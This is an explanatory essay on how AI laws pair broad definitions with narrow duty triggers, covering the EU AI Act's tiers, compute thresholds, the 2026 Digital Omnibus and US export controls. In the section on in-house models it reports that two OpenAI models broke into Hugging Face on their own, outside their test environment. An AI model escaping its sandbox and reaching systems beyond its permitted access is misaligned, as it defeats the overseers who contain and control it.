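# Wide Definitions with Narrow Duties in the Regulation of Frontier AI

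## What it means to define widely and impose duties narrowly

Many laws that apply to advanced AI define a broad class of things but impose substantial duties on only a small part of it. The EU AI Act covers most software that draws inferences from its inputs, but its main duties apply only to certain uses and to the largest models. American export controls cover nearly everything that can cross a border, though few shipments require a licence. The American state laws on frontier models (the most capable models of their day) define AI broadly, then use tests of computing power and revenue to limit their duties to a handful of developers. The advocacy group ARI (2026) counted three states with such laws in August 2026.

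AI changes fast, so a law that defines it narrowly may no longer fit the technology two years later. But the European Commission, in its *AI Act* overview, says most AI systems pose limited to no risk, so a law that burdened all of them would be hard to defend. Drafters therefore separate what a law can cover from whom it currently burdens.

### The parts of such a rule

A law's covered class is everything that meets its opening definition, whether or not it carries duties. This class is very wide in the AI Act. The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* covers any machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The trigger is the test that determines which part of the covered class has duties. Those duties might include testing a model for dangerous abilities, reporting accidents or applying for a licence.

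*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives a short example of how such a law could be worded. One sentence defines a kind of research broadly, as any activity intended to train advanced models on large and varied data so that they can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. A second sentence applies the law only to a developer that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A university laboratory training a modest language model would therefore meet the definition but have no duties under the law. The paper deliberately leaves the duties blank, because the same spending threshold could trigger light or heavy ones.

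Some laws impose a light baseline duty, such as registration or record-keeping, on all or most of the covered class. This lets the regulator see what falls just below the trigger for heavier duties. The AI Act largely lacks such a duty, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing labels the lowest of its risk tiers "not regulated".

Most of the substance of such a law is in the conditions that trigger its duties. A later revision of *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) calls the term "AI" in the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act an "empty shell", because the annexes listing techniques and high-risk applications determined the draft's actual scope. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for legislative staff, similarly advises that companion terms such as "high-risk system" often matter as much as the definition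 of AI.

### Two rival designs

A legislature could instead write a narrow definition and give everything inside it the same duties. Schuett offers a sample sentence for such a law, which would apply to facial recognition systems for law enforcement that use supervised learning (training on labelled examples). Anyone outside that description could ignore the law. Schuett objects to wide definitions on legal grounds. Under the EU principle of proportionality, a measure may not go further than its purpose requires, and every definition of AI he surveyed included harmless things such as game-playing programs.

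The other alternative is a wide definition that imposes the same duties on everyone it covers. Pure examples are rare, but a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, came close. As Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it, developers, distributors and all business users except small ones would have had to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a person's access to jobs or services. The bill defined "decision" so loosely that this condition excluded little. On their reading, an employer who posted a vacancy on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the post.

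The layered design falls between these two. O'Shaughnessy (2022) recommends it in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI Is Agreeing on a Definition*. Legislators would write a broad definition, and agencies, which can move faster, would write precise ones beneath it. He also wants simple software covered, citing the British exam-grading algorithm of 2020, which used decades-old statistical methods and still caused a public scandal. But he notes that a wide definition can cause problems too. A New York City task force on automated decision systems got stuck on whether its definition included spreadsheet formulas, and by the end of its eighteen months it had narrowed its goal to deciding which systems to oversee.

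Drafting advice can support either the layered design or the narrow one. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* that a good definition should mark the outer boundary of a law and leave risk tiers to secondary instruments, so that the detail can change without a new statute. This favours the layered design. But in the same list of criteria they ask that a definition include only the systems the law intends to govern, which favours the narrow one.

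### A worked example

Suppose a law covers 1,000 AI systems, of which 50 are dangerous in the sense the legislature cares about. Its trigger selects 100 systems, and 40 of those are dangerous.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger selects | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Trigger leaves alone | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The rule is over-inclusive in 60 cases, where it burdens systems it doesn't need to cover, and under-inclusive in 10, where it misses dangerous systems. The trigger therefore catches four-fifths of the dangerous systems, but most of the systems it catches are harmless. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on the duty imposed, which the table does not show. Covering 60 systems unnecessarily is a small burden if the duty is a two-page notice, but may not be if it is a year of testing.

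Identical duties for the whole class would remove the 10 misses but raise the over-inclusions from 60 to 950. If the narrow definition uses the same test as the layered law's trigger, it selects the same 100 systems, with the same 60 over-inclusions and 10 misses. The two laws would therefore have the same results on the day they take effect.

The two laws differ once someone finds the 10 dangerous systems that both miss. Under the layered law, these systems are already in the covered class, so a regulator with the power to loosen the trigger can do so without new legislation. Suppose the trigger now selects 150 systems, 47 of them dangerous. Misses fall to 3, but over-inclusions rise to 103. Under the narrow law, the same 10 systems are outside the statute, and reaching them requires an amendment.

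Even a wide definition can leave out dangerous products. Suppose there are five, of a kind its drafters never thought of, outside the 1,000 it covers. A trigger that selected the entire class would still miss them, and covering them would again require a new statute. Something like this nearly happened with generative AI. Many laws borrow wording from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, whose older definition covered systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. As O'Shaughnessy pointed out weeks before ChatGPT appeared, that arguably left out systems that generate text and images. The EU's drafters had added "content" to their version in time.

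### Models, compute and proxies

AI laws attach duties to both models and systems, which are different things. For present-day AI, Sun and colleagues define a model as the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) together with the architecture that arranges them. A system is one or more models plus an interface and any other components that connect them to the world. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains a model. The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Such models are hard to write laws for because the developer cannot foresee what customers will do with them, so a list of dangerous uses will always be incomplete.

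Regulators have mostly sorted these models by training compute. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters as it processes large amounts of data, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Most of these are floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are calculations on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP here is a total, not a speed, though Ball and Ramakrishnan mistakenly define it as operations "per second". According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 such chips running for a week, and reaching the American threshold of 10^26 would take ten times as many.

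Legislators use compute as a measurable proxy for what they care about. The European Commission says its threshold of 10^25 training operations is meant to capture "the most advanced models", and adds that which models count as the most advanced may change. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and either proxy can fail. Developers find ways to get more capability from less compute, and since late 2024 many models have gained much of their performance by computing for longer when they answer, which a count of training operations leaves out. Capability doesn't always indicate risk either, since a very capable model may be safe in the setting where people use it. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, calls a rule that relies on a failed proxy an example of the "governance misspecification problem".

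Heim and Koessler concede that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and that more efficient algorithms may weaken the link over time. They wrote in May 2024, before the shift towards models that spend longer computing their answers. They still defend compute as an initial filter because developers can estimate it before training starts, it is easy to calculate, and outsiders such as the companies that rent out the chips can check it. Under their scheme, crossing the threshold should lead to notification and closer study, and which precautions stay should depend on the results. In the worked example, this would let many of the 60 harmless systems leave the scheme after a test, but it would not address the 10 systems that never reached the filter.

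### Kinds of trigger

A trigger can be based on a number, but it can also be based on use, meaning what somebody does with a system, such as sorting job applications. Most of the AI Act's high-risk AI systems get their status this way. A use trigger is closely tied to the harm, but it takes effect only once the system is put to that use. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that some of the worst risks, such as a model that deceives people, arise in training, before anyone uses the model, and that no user could correct them.

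Laws commonly use numerical thresholds to impose duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the governor's request, cites the $250 billion in assets above which American banks face closer supervision and the 45 million monthly users that bring an online platform under the EU's strictest platform rules. The working group judges any such measure by when it becomes known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it. User counts track a model's influence better than compute does, but nobody has them before release. Tests for dangerous abilities are closer still to the purpose of the rules, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a danger brings duties, developers have an incentive not to look. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI by performance, as any AI no more than a year behind the best, but notes that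 regulators more often use compute, revenue or spending.

An entity-based trigger depends on characteristics of the company. The California working group warns against using generic ones, such as head count, because small firms like the Chinese developer DeepSeek can build influential models, while huge firms in other industries may only be experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold of a billion dollars in AI research spending largely avoids this problem, though it would miss a developer that reached the frontier for less.

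Finally, a regulator can decide case by case which models face stricter duties. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may designate a general-purpose model as one with systemic risk, the Act's most demanding tier for models, even if it falls below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Designation can cover models that the threshold misses, but it depends on the Commission's judgement, which the company may contest.

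Drafters can join triggers with "or" or "and", and the choice affects which models a law covers. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, at first covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP *or* expected to perform as well as models trained with that much compute. The final version required more than 10^26 FLOP *and* a training cost above $100 million. *Legal Considerations* explains that "or" helps avoid missing models that should be covered, while "and" helps avoid covering models that shouldn't be.

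### Who can move the line

In the worked example, a regulator loosened the trigger at will. Real statutes give regulators less freedom. The last version of SB 1047 would have let an agency reset the compute figure starting in 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million figure. The AI Act lets the Commission amend the Act's compute threshold by delegated act. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, requires only an annual reassessment, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

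Even in the EU the power has gaps. One test for high-risk status is whether an AI system is a "safety component" of a product, a term defined in the Act itself. That definition proved too loose. According to a recital in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it risked extending high-risk status further than the Act's own approach justified. The error concerned systems the Act already covered, but the European Parliament and Council still had to pass a new regulation to fix it. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended the rule that courts defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so an agency that wants to redraw a line needs clear permission from Congress. Permission to change a number may also not extend to changing what the number measures, and the California working group wants both. The layered design gets its flexibility at least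 as much from these grants of power as from its wide definition.

### Two claims in dispute

Defenders say this design survives technical change because a wide definition still covers new systems as the trigger changes. Critics say the trigger invites avoidance and produces arbitrary results. Avoidance means lawfully arranging to stay outside the trigger, for instance by stopping a training run at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. It differs from evasion, which means unlawfully hiding that the trigger applies, for instance by falsifying the logs. Critics call the results arbitrary because risk mostly varies by degree, yet a threshold can impose very different duties on the developers of two nearly identical models.

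The two camps disagree about how a developer could avoid a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler think compute is hard to game, because a developer who trains with less of it generally gets a weaker and so less risky model. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the count is open to argument, such as over whether to include failed runs or the compute used to generate artificial training data. A developer could settle such questions in its own favour and stay under the threshold without changing its model.

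Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of this dispute. Legal texts establish who may change a trigger for duties and by how much, but not whether anyone will. Legal and economic theory can identify when a threshold within a wide definition works better than a narrow definition, and predict where firms are likely to cluster just below it. Counts and forecasts of models show how quickly a fixed numerical threshold stops picking out the models its drafters intended. Classification studies, in which people sort real systems into a law's categories, show what share of systems carry duties and how often careful readers disagree, which is a very direct measure of arbitrariness. Companies' conduct near a threshold can reveal avoidance, but motives are hard to read, and a model may fall just below it by chance. Court cases test whether a designation survives challenge. A disaster at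 a firm below the threshold shows how much harm one miss can do, but it is weak evidence of how common misses are.

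## The EU AI Act: one definition, several tiers of duties

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sorts AI systems into tiers mainly by what people use them for, and general-purpose AI models into separate tiers mainly by training compute. A company that sells a chatbot built on its own model has to classify both the chatbot and the model.

### What counts as an AI system

The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break the definition in Article 3(1) into seven elements. An AI system must run on a machine, have some degree of autonomy, have explicit or implicit objectives, and infer from its inputs outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment. It may also adapt after deployment.

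Most of these elements exclude few systems. All software runs on a machine, and the Commission would even count a biological computer. The word "may" makes adaptation optional. A system is autonomous enough if it can produce an output that nobody specified exactly, even if a person has to type in every input. Whether a system counts therefore depends almost entirely on inference, which the Commission calls a "key, indispensable condition". A system meets this condition if its developers used machine learning, or logic- and knowledge-based methods that reason from facts and rules supplied by experts. A spam filter that learned from labelled emails qualifies, and so does an early expert system for diagnosing disease.

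The Commission's 2021 draft instead covered software whose developers had used at least one technique listed in an annex. The annex named machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods, and statistical, search and optimisation methods. The Commission could have updated that list by delegated act, a measure that changes details of an EU law without a full new legislative procedure. Legislators replaced the annex with wording close to the OECD's. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 12*, they wanted to match the work of international organisations and leave room for rapid technical change. The change also removed the Commission's proposed power to update the definition's scope, though it can amend many other parts of the final Act by delegated act.

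The Commission can still interpret the definition, and it first published guidelines in February 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The guidelines exclude software that improves or speeds up established optimisation methods, basic data processing such as a spreadsheet or sales dashboard, classical heuristics (problem-solving by fixed rules of thumb), and simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. Some of the excluded software uses machine learning, such as the Commission's example of a learned model that approximates cloud physics in a weather simulation.

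The grounds for exclusion have little to do with risk. The Commission treats many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing, and it excludes any system whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. The boundary is also hard to follow, because the guidelines exclude a chess program that searches through possible moves as a classical heuristic but list search and optimisation among the techniques that bring a system within the definition. The Commission concedes that no exhaustive list is possible, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

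### The dispute over its width

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued for a wide definition in a March 2022 article for *Wired*, *Europe Is in Danger of Using the Wrong Definition of AI*. National governments were then considering a definition that would have excluded much conventional software. Bryson objected that a company could escape oversight by switching to rule-based software or a decision tree, which can hurt people just as badly if its programmers are careless or corrupt. She also thought a narrow definition would give firms that wanted the prestige and funding attached to AI a reason to choose the most opaque design available. She argued that the tiers already kept a wide definition from being too burdensome, since the original draft placed no new duties on the AI in computer games and vacuum cleaners.

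The opposing arguments were Schuett's proportionality objection and the more practical complaint that every software company would have to check whether its products counted as AI. Legislators compromised by keeping Article 3(1) wide and adding in Recital 12 that the definition should not cover simpler traditional software or systems that only execute rules written by people.

This could affect credit scoring, which the Act lists as high-risk. Many lenders score applicants with logistic regression, a long-established statistical method that combines a few facts about a person into a probability of default. The guidelines mention "linear or logistic regression methods" in their passage on excluded optimisation systems. The sentence is badly drafted and may refer only to software that speeds such methods up. If it excludes the methods themselves, a lender could take its scoring system outside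 the Act by replacing a neural network with a regression, which is the move Bryson predicted. Adding to the high-risk list would not bring the system back under the Act, because the list applies only to AI systems.

The law firm CMS, in *"AI systems" within the meaning of the AI Act*, calls "AI system" probably the most important term in the regulation. CMS is right about cases like the lender's, where a system would bring heavy duties if it counted as AI. For most companies, Schuett's phrase "empty shell" is more accurate, because meeting the definition gives them almost no duties.

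### The tiers for systems

The Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. The rest fall into the tiers below. The dates reflect the Act as amended by the Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 regulation.

| Tier | Trigger | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited (Article 5) | A listed practice, such as social scoring | Do not sell or use | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the newest bans |
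| High-risk by use (Article 6(2)) | A use listed in Annex III | Full set of high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk by product (Article 6(1)) | A safety role in a regulated product | Full set of high-risk duties | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency (Article 50) | Chatbots, synthetic media, emotion recognition and similar | Tell people; mark content | 2 August 2026 |
| Everything else | None | Support staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025 |

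A system can be in more than one tier. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants would need to disclose that it is a machine and would probably also be high-risk.

The newest prohibitions concern AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. So-called nudification apps were already AI systems under Article 3(1), so the definition did not need to change. But the Act does not allow additions to Article 5 by delegated act, so the European Parliament and Council had to legislate. A provider of a general image generator also breaks the ban if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against them, so the ban effectively requires such providers to install safeguards.

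Among AI systems, those classed as high-risk carry the Act's heaviest duties. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and test for accuracy and security. Before selling the system, the provider must also put it through a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the requirements.

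Under the product route, a system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by the EU product laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product must require a conformity assessment by an outside body. These products include medical devices, lifts and toys. The Omnibus narrowed this route. An AI feature that only makes a lift run more efficiently no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. A product that needs outside assessment only because of radio interference no longer meets the second condition. The legislators also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the Act's high-risk duties don't apply directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery rules by August 2028.

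The use route depends on Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area it lists specific uses, such as ranking job applicants. The Commission can add uses within these areas by delegated act if they pose comparable risks, but covering a use outside them would require new legislation.

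### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Annex III alone would cover a lot of harmless office software, so Article 6(3) exempts some of it. A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets any one of four conditions. It may perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories. It may improve finished human work, such as the wording of a letter. It may look for departures from past decisions, as when a school checks whether a teacher's marks have drifted, provided it doesn't replace or influence the human assessment without proper review. Or it may do preparatory work, such as translating a file before an official reads it. However, a system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people. The exemption could therefore apply to software that removes duplicate job applications, but not to software that scores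 the applicants.

The provider decides whether its own system qualifies. It must write down its assessment before the system goes on the market, give it to national authorities on request, and enter the system in a public EU database. An authority that disagrees can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. This arrangement spares regulators from assessing every simple tool, such as a document sorter, but the provider making the first decision saves money if the stricter duties don't apply.

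The database entry makes that decision visible, and the Omnibus weakened it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed ending registration for exempted systems. The Parliament and Council kept registration, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but deleted from the form the list of countries where the system is on sale and the short summary of why the provider considers it exempt. Outsiders will be able to see which condition a company relies on, but not its reasoning.

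The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on Article 6 by 2 February 2026, with practical examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not. The Commission missed that deadline and issued a draft on 19 May 2026. DLA Piper's list, which runs to late July, includes no final version.

### Getting onto the model ladder

The Act defines general-purpose models by their "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of tasks, which a small developer would struggle to measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add an indicative criterion, under which a model should normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. The Commission chose this figure because a recital in the Act treats a billion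 parameters as a sign of generality, and training a model of that size on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute.

An earlier draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes, and treated it as a presumption. The Commission raised it after concluding that the models it had found below 10^23 came from academic and non-profit groups and were not typical of what the Act should cover. The new threshold sorts the small models on the Commission's own list only roughly. The largest, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, falls below it at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while the smallest, with 600 million parameters, falls above it at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. A test based on the recital's one billion parameters would have reversed both results.

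This matters less than it might, because what a model can do overrides the criterion. A model that used 10^24 FLOP but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while one below the threshold still counts if it can do a wide range of tasks.

Under the Commission's test, a company that modifies somebody else's model, for instance by fine-tuning it, becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a modifier who knows this can use up to 10^25 FLOP without becoming a provider, while one who can't determine the figure can use only about 3.3 × 10^24. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this level,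 so for now nearly everyone who adapts an existing model has no duties as a model provider, however much the adaptation changes what the model will do.

### How to count

Developers can estimate compute in either of two ways. With the hardware method they multiply the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed in use:

C = N × L × H × U

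Ten thousand chips rated at 10^15 operations per second, running for 100 days at 35% of their peak, come to about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The other method works from the model's design. For many large language models it comes down to

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data.

Ball and Ramakrishnan thought a developer could argue that it fell under a threshold, partly by disputing what counts toward the total. The Commission has left less room for that argument. For the 10^25 threshold, a developer must in general count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning. If it generates 100 artificial training examples and keeps the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. Failed experiments and safety testing don't count. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision.

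Two exclusions make it easier for a developer to stay under the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Compute spent generating synthetic data doesn't count if the data is publicly accessible. In distillation, where a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, the compute used to train the larger model doesn't count. A developer with a very large model could therefore use it to produce a strong small one well below the threshold. This weakens Heim and Koessler's argument that a developer who stays under a threshold generally ends up with a weaker model.

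Estimates may also be off by 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25.

### The presumption of systemic risk

Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Because developers plan their compute in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins, so notification can come months before the model exists. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute, because any later training it does counts towards the same model's total.

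A provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing in its notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, using benchmark results or forecasts of them as support. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't succeed by pointing to its safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still has risks that somebody must keep assessing. Its best argument is that the model is not among the most advanced.

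That argument should get easier to make over time, because the Commission compares a model with others at the time of notification. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP might have been near the frontier in 2023 and far behind it in 2026. Rebuttal can therefore correct for an ageing threshold, but only for one model at a time and at the developer's expense.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and reach. The Act presumes that reach is high once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but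 only on the basis of new facts.

### Three models on the ladder

The table compares three language models that differ only in size and training data. The first might have 2 billion parameters and be trained on 4.2 trillion tokens, which takes about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The second might have 7 billion parameters and 12 trillion training tokens, and the third 400 billion parameters and 12.5 trillion tokens.

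| Duty | 5 × 10^22 | 5 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, for authorities on request | No | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | No | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
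| Model evaluations; assessing and reducing systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | No | No | Yes |

The first four duties in the table come from Article 53, notification from Article 52, and the last three duties from Article 55. Article 53 mostly requires paperwork, which a developer can largely finish before release and then update. Article 55 requires work for as long as the model is in use, and releasing the model as open source doesn't remove any of it.

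The first model would count as a general-purpose model, despite its training compute, if better training methods made it good at a wide range of tasks. The second model's developer has the same duties as the developer of a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 18 times as much compute. If the larger model's developer used about 20% more compute, it would take on every duty in the right-hand column.

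### Models that stay in-house

The model duties apply to providers that place a model on the EU market. The Commission interprets this to include models that a company uses only internally, if it uses them for processes that are essential to a product or service for others or that affect people's rights in the EU. A bank that trained a general-purpose model and used it only to process customers' loan applications would probably be covered.

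A model that a developer uses purely for its own research probably isn't covered, because the definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. It is less clear whether the duties cover a powerful internal model that generates training data for a smaller commercial one. Generating that data might count as an internal process essential to a product, but the guidelines don't address it. If it doesn't count, the duties don't apply to the internal model because it is never on the market, and its training compute doesn't count towards the commercial model's total.

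In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, outside their test environment. 高 (Gao, 2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post. Whether the Act covers a model under test depends largely on the developer's plans. If the developer plans to release the model, the Commission treats it as regulated from the start of its main training run. If the developer never intends to release the model or build a service on it, the Act may not apply.

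### The Omnibus and the baseline duties

The Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Most of the high-risk duties would have begun less than a week after that. The Parliament and Council postponed the duties for Annex III uses by sixteen months and those for products by a year because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

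The delay also lets more systems qualify for an exemption. High-risk duties don't apply to a system already on the market when those duties begin, unless its design later changes significantly. The legislators explained that one unit on the market is enough, so a company that sells one copy of a hiring tool before 2 December 2027 can keep selling identical copies afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. For other systems, the exemption rewards an early launch and discourages later improvements, including ones that would make the system safer.

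Until the Omnibus, one substantial duty applied across the covered class. Article 4 required every provider and deployer of an AI system (a deployer is an organisation that uses one in its work) to ensure that its staff had sufficient AI literacy. The Commission's remark that most systems face no requirements was therefore true of the systems but not of the organisations behind them. Under the new Article 4, those organisations must "take measures to support" literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The legislators cited the burden on smaller firms. The Commission had wanted to go further and have governments encourage literacy instead.

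Literacy training never helped regulators much in seeing what lies below the triggers, because it gives them no information about any system. The register of exempted systems does, but only within Annex III's eight areas. Legislators weakened both in the same regulation, which suggests that light, broad duties are hard to defend politically, because they fall on many firms and most of those firms can fairly say that their own system is harmless. The tiers for models are somewhat more informative. Article 53 requires every provider above the lower threshold to publish a summary of its training data, though providers give their technical documents to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for models, only on request.

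### Enforcement, and the line at 10^25

The model duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

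Enforcement for high-risk systems is further behind, because national authorities are responsible for most of it. Gao reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point was.

The Commission has had the power to change the 10^25 threshold since August 2024. A delegated act takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, which they can extend to six, so a change could be in force within a year of work starting. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that prioritized a review of the threshold for the year and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that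 experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

The Omnibus did not change Article 51, and the European Commission's official text, current to 27 July 2026, keeps the original threshold. No amendment, designation or successful rebuttal had come to light by early December 2026. The evidence is weaker for rebuttals than for the other two. An amendment must appear in the Official Journal, and a designated model would appear on the list of models with systemic risk that the Act requires the Commission to publish. A model whose provider had made a successful rebuttal would be absent from that list.

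## Export controls: nearly everything is covered, few exports need a licence

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main American rules on exporting civilian and dual-use goods (those with both civil and military uses). While the AI Act covers only software that draws inferences, the EAR cover almost anything an American company might sell abroad, including a bag of flour and an AI model's weights (its trained parameters). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the regulations. The main duty they impose, getting a licence before exporting, applies to a very small part of American trade.

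### What the regulations cover

Items that the EAR covers are "subject to the EAR". *Part 730*, BIS's introduction to the regulations, describes this class largely by what it excludes. An item that warrants control, even a purely civilian one, is covered unless another agency has exclusive control of it or a specific exclusion applies. Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, a report for Congress, conclude that nearly all items of American origin are subject to the EAR.

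American goods stay subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) after they leave the country, so a German firm that resells an American machine to Brazil has to check the rules too. The EAR also cover foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts, or that are the direct product of certain American technology. The definition of "export" is also wide, so an engineer in California who explains controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same room may have exported it.

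The two main exclusions from the EAR are most weapons, which the State Department controls under its own rules, and technology and software that are already public, except for some encryption software and some files for making firearms.

### From the item to the licence

BIS's *Part 732* lists numbered steps for exporters to work out whether they need a licence. That depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it and what else they do.

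The exporter starts by classifying the item. The Commerce Control List describes sensitive goods, software and technology in entries, of which there were about 500 according to the Government Accountability Office's *Analysis of Data for Exports Regulated by the Department of Commerce* (2006). Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and gives the reasons for control. For example, ECCN 6A007, which covers gravity meters, is controlled for national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism reasons. Anything subject to the EAR that no entry describes is classified as EAR99. Exporters classify their own goods, and if they misclassify an item that needs a licence, they still need the licence. They can ask BIS for a ruling, which took about 60 days on average in fiscal 2021, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

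The exporter of a listed item then checks the Country Chart, a grid of countries against reasons for control. If the chart has an X where the destination meets one of the item's reasons for control, the export needs a licence. The same item can need a licence for one country but not another. The chart does not apply to EAR99 goods, and a few heavily sanctioned countries, such as Cuba and Iran, have separate rules.

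Even with an X, the exporter may not have to apply, because a licence exception may allow the shipment on stated conditions. One exception lets many listed items go to low-risk countries if the buyer first acknowledges the conditions in writing.

The exporter must also check who the buyer is and how the item will be used, whatever the list and the chart show. These checks apply to everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods, and licence exceptions generally don't override them.

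Even when they need no licence, exporters must keep records for five years and, in most cases, file a declaration of what they shipped. The AI Act mostly lacks baseline duties of this kind. GAO found in 2006 that BIS occasionally consulted the declarations for enforcement but had never analysed the unlicensed trade as a whole, though it was setting up an office to do so.

### The catch-all controls

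During the Cold War the United States and its allies kept lists of goods that their companies could not sell to the Soviet bloc. Lists work better for controlling advanced technology than for controlling the ordinary pipes and valves that a government needs to build its first chemical weapons plant. Fergusson and colleagues trace the American catch-all controls to the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative of the early 1990s, when President George H. W. Bush's administration turned its attention to the spread of such weapons.

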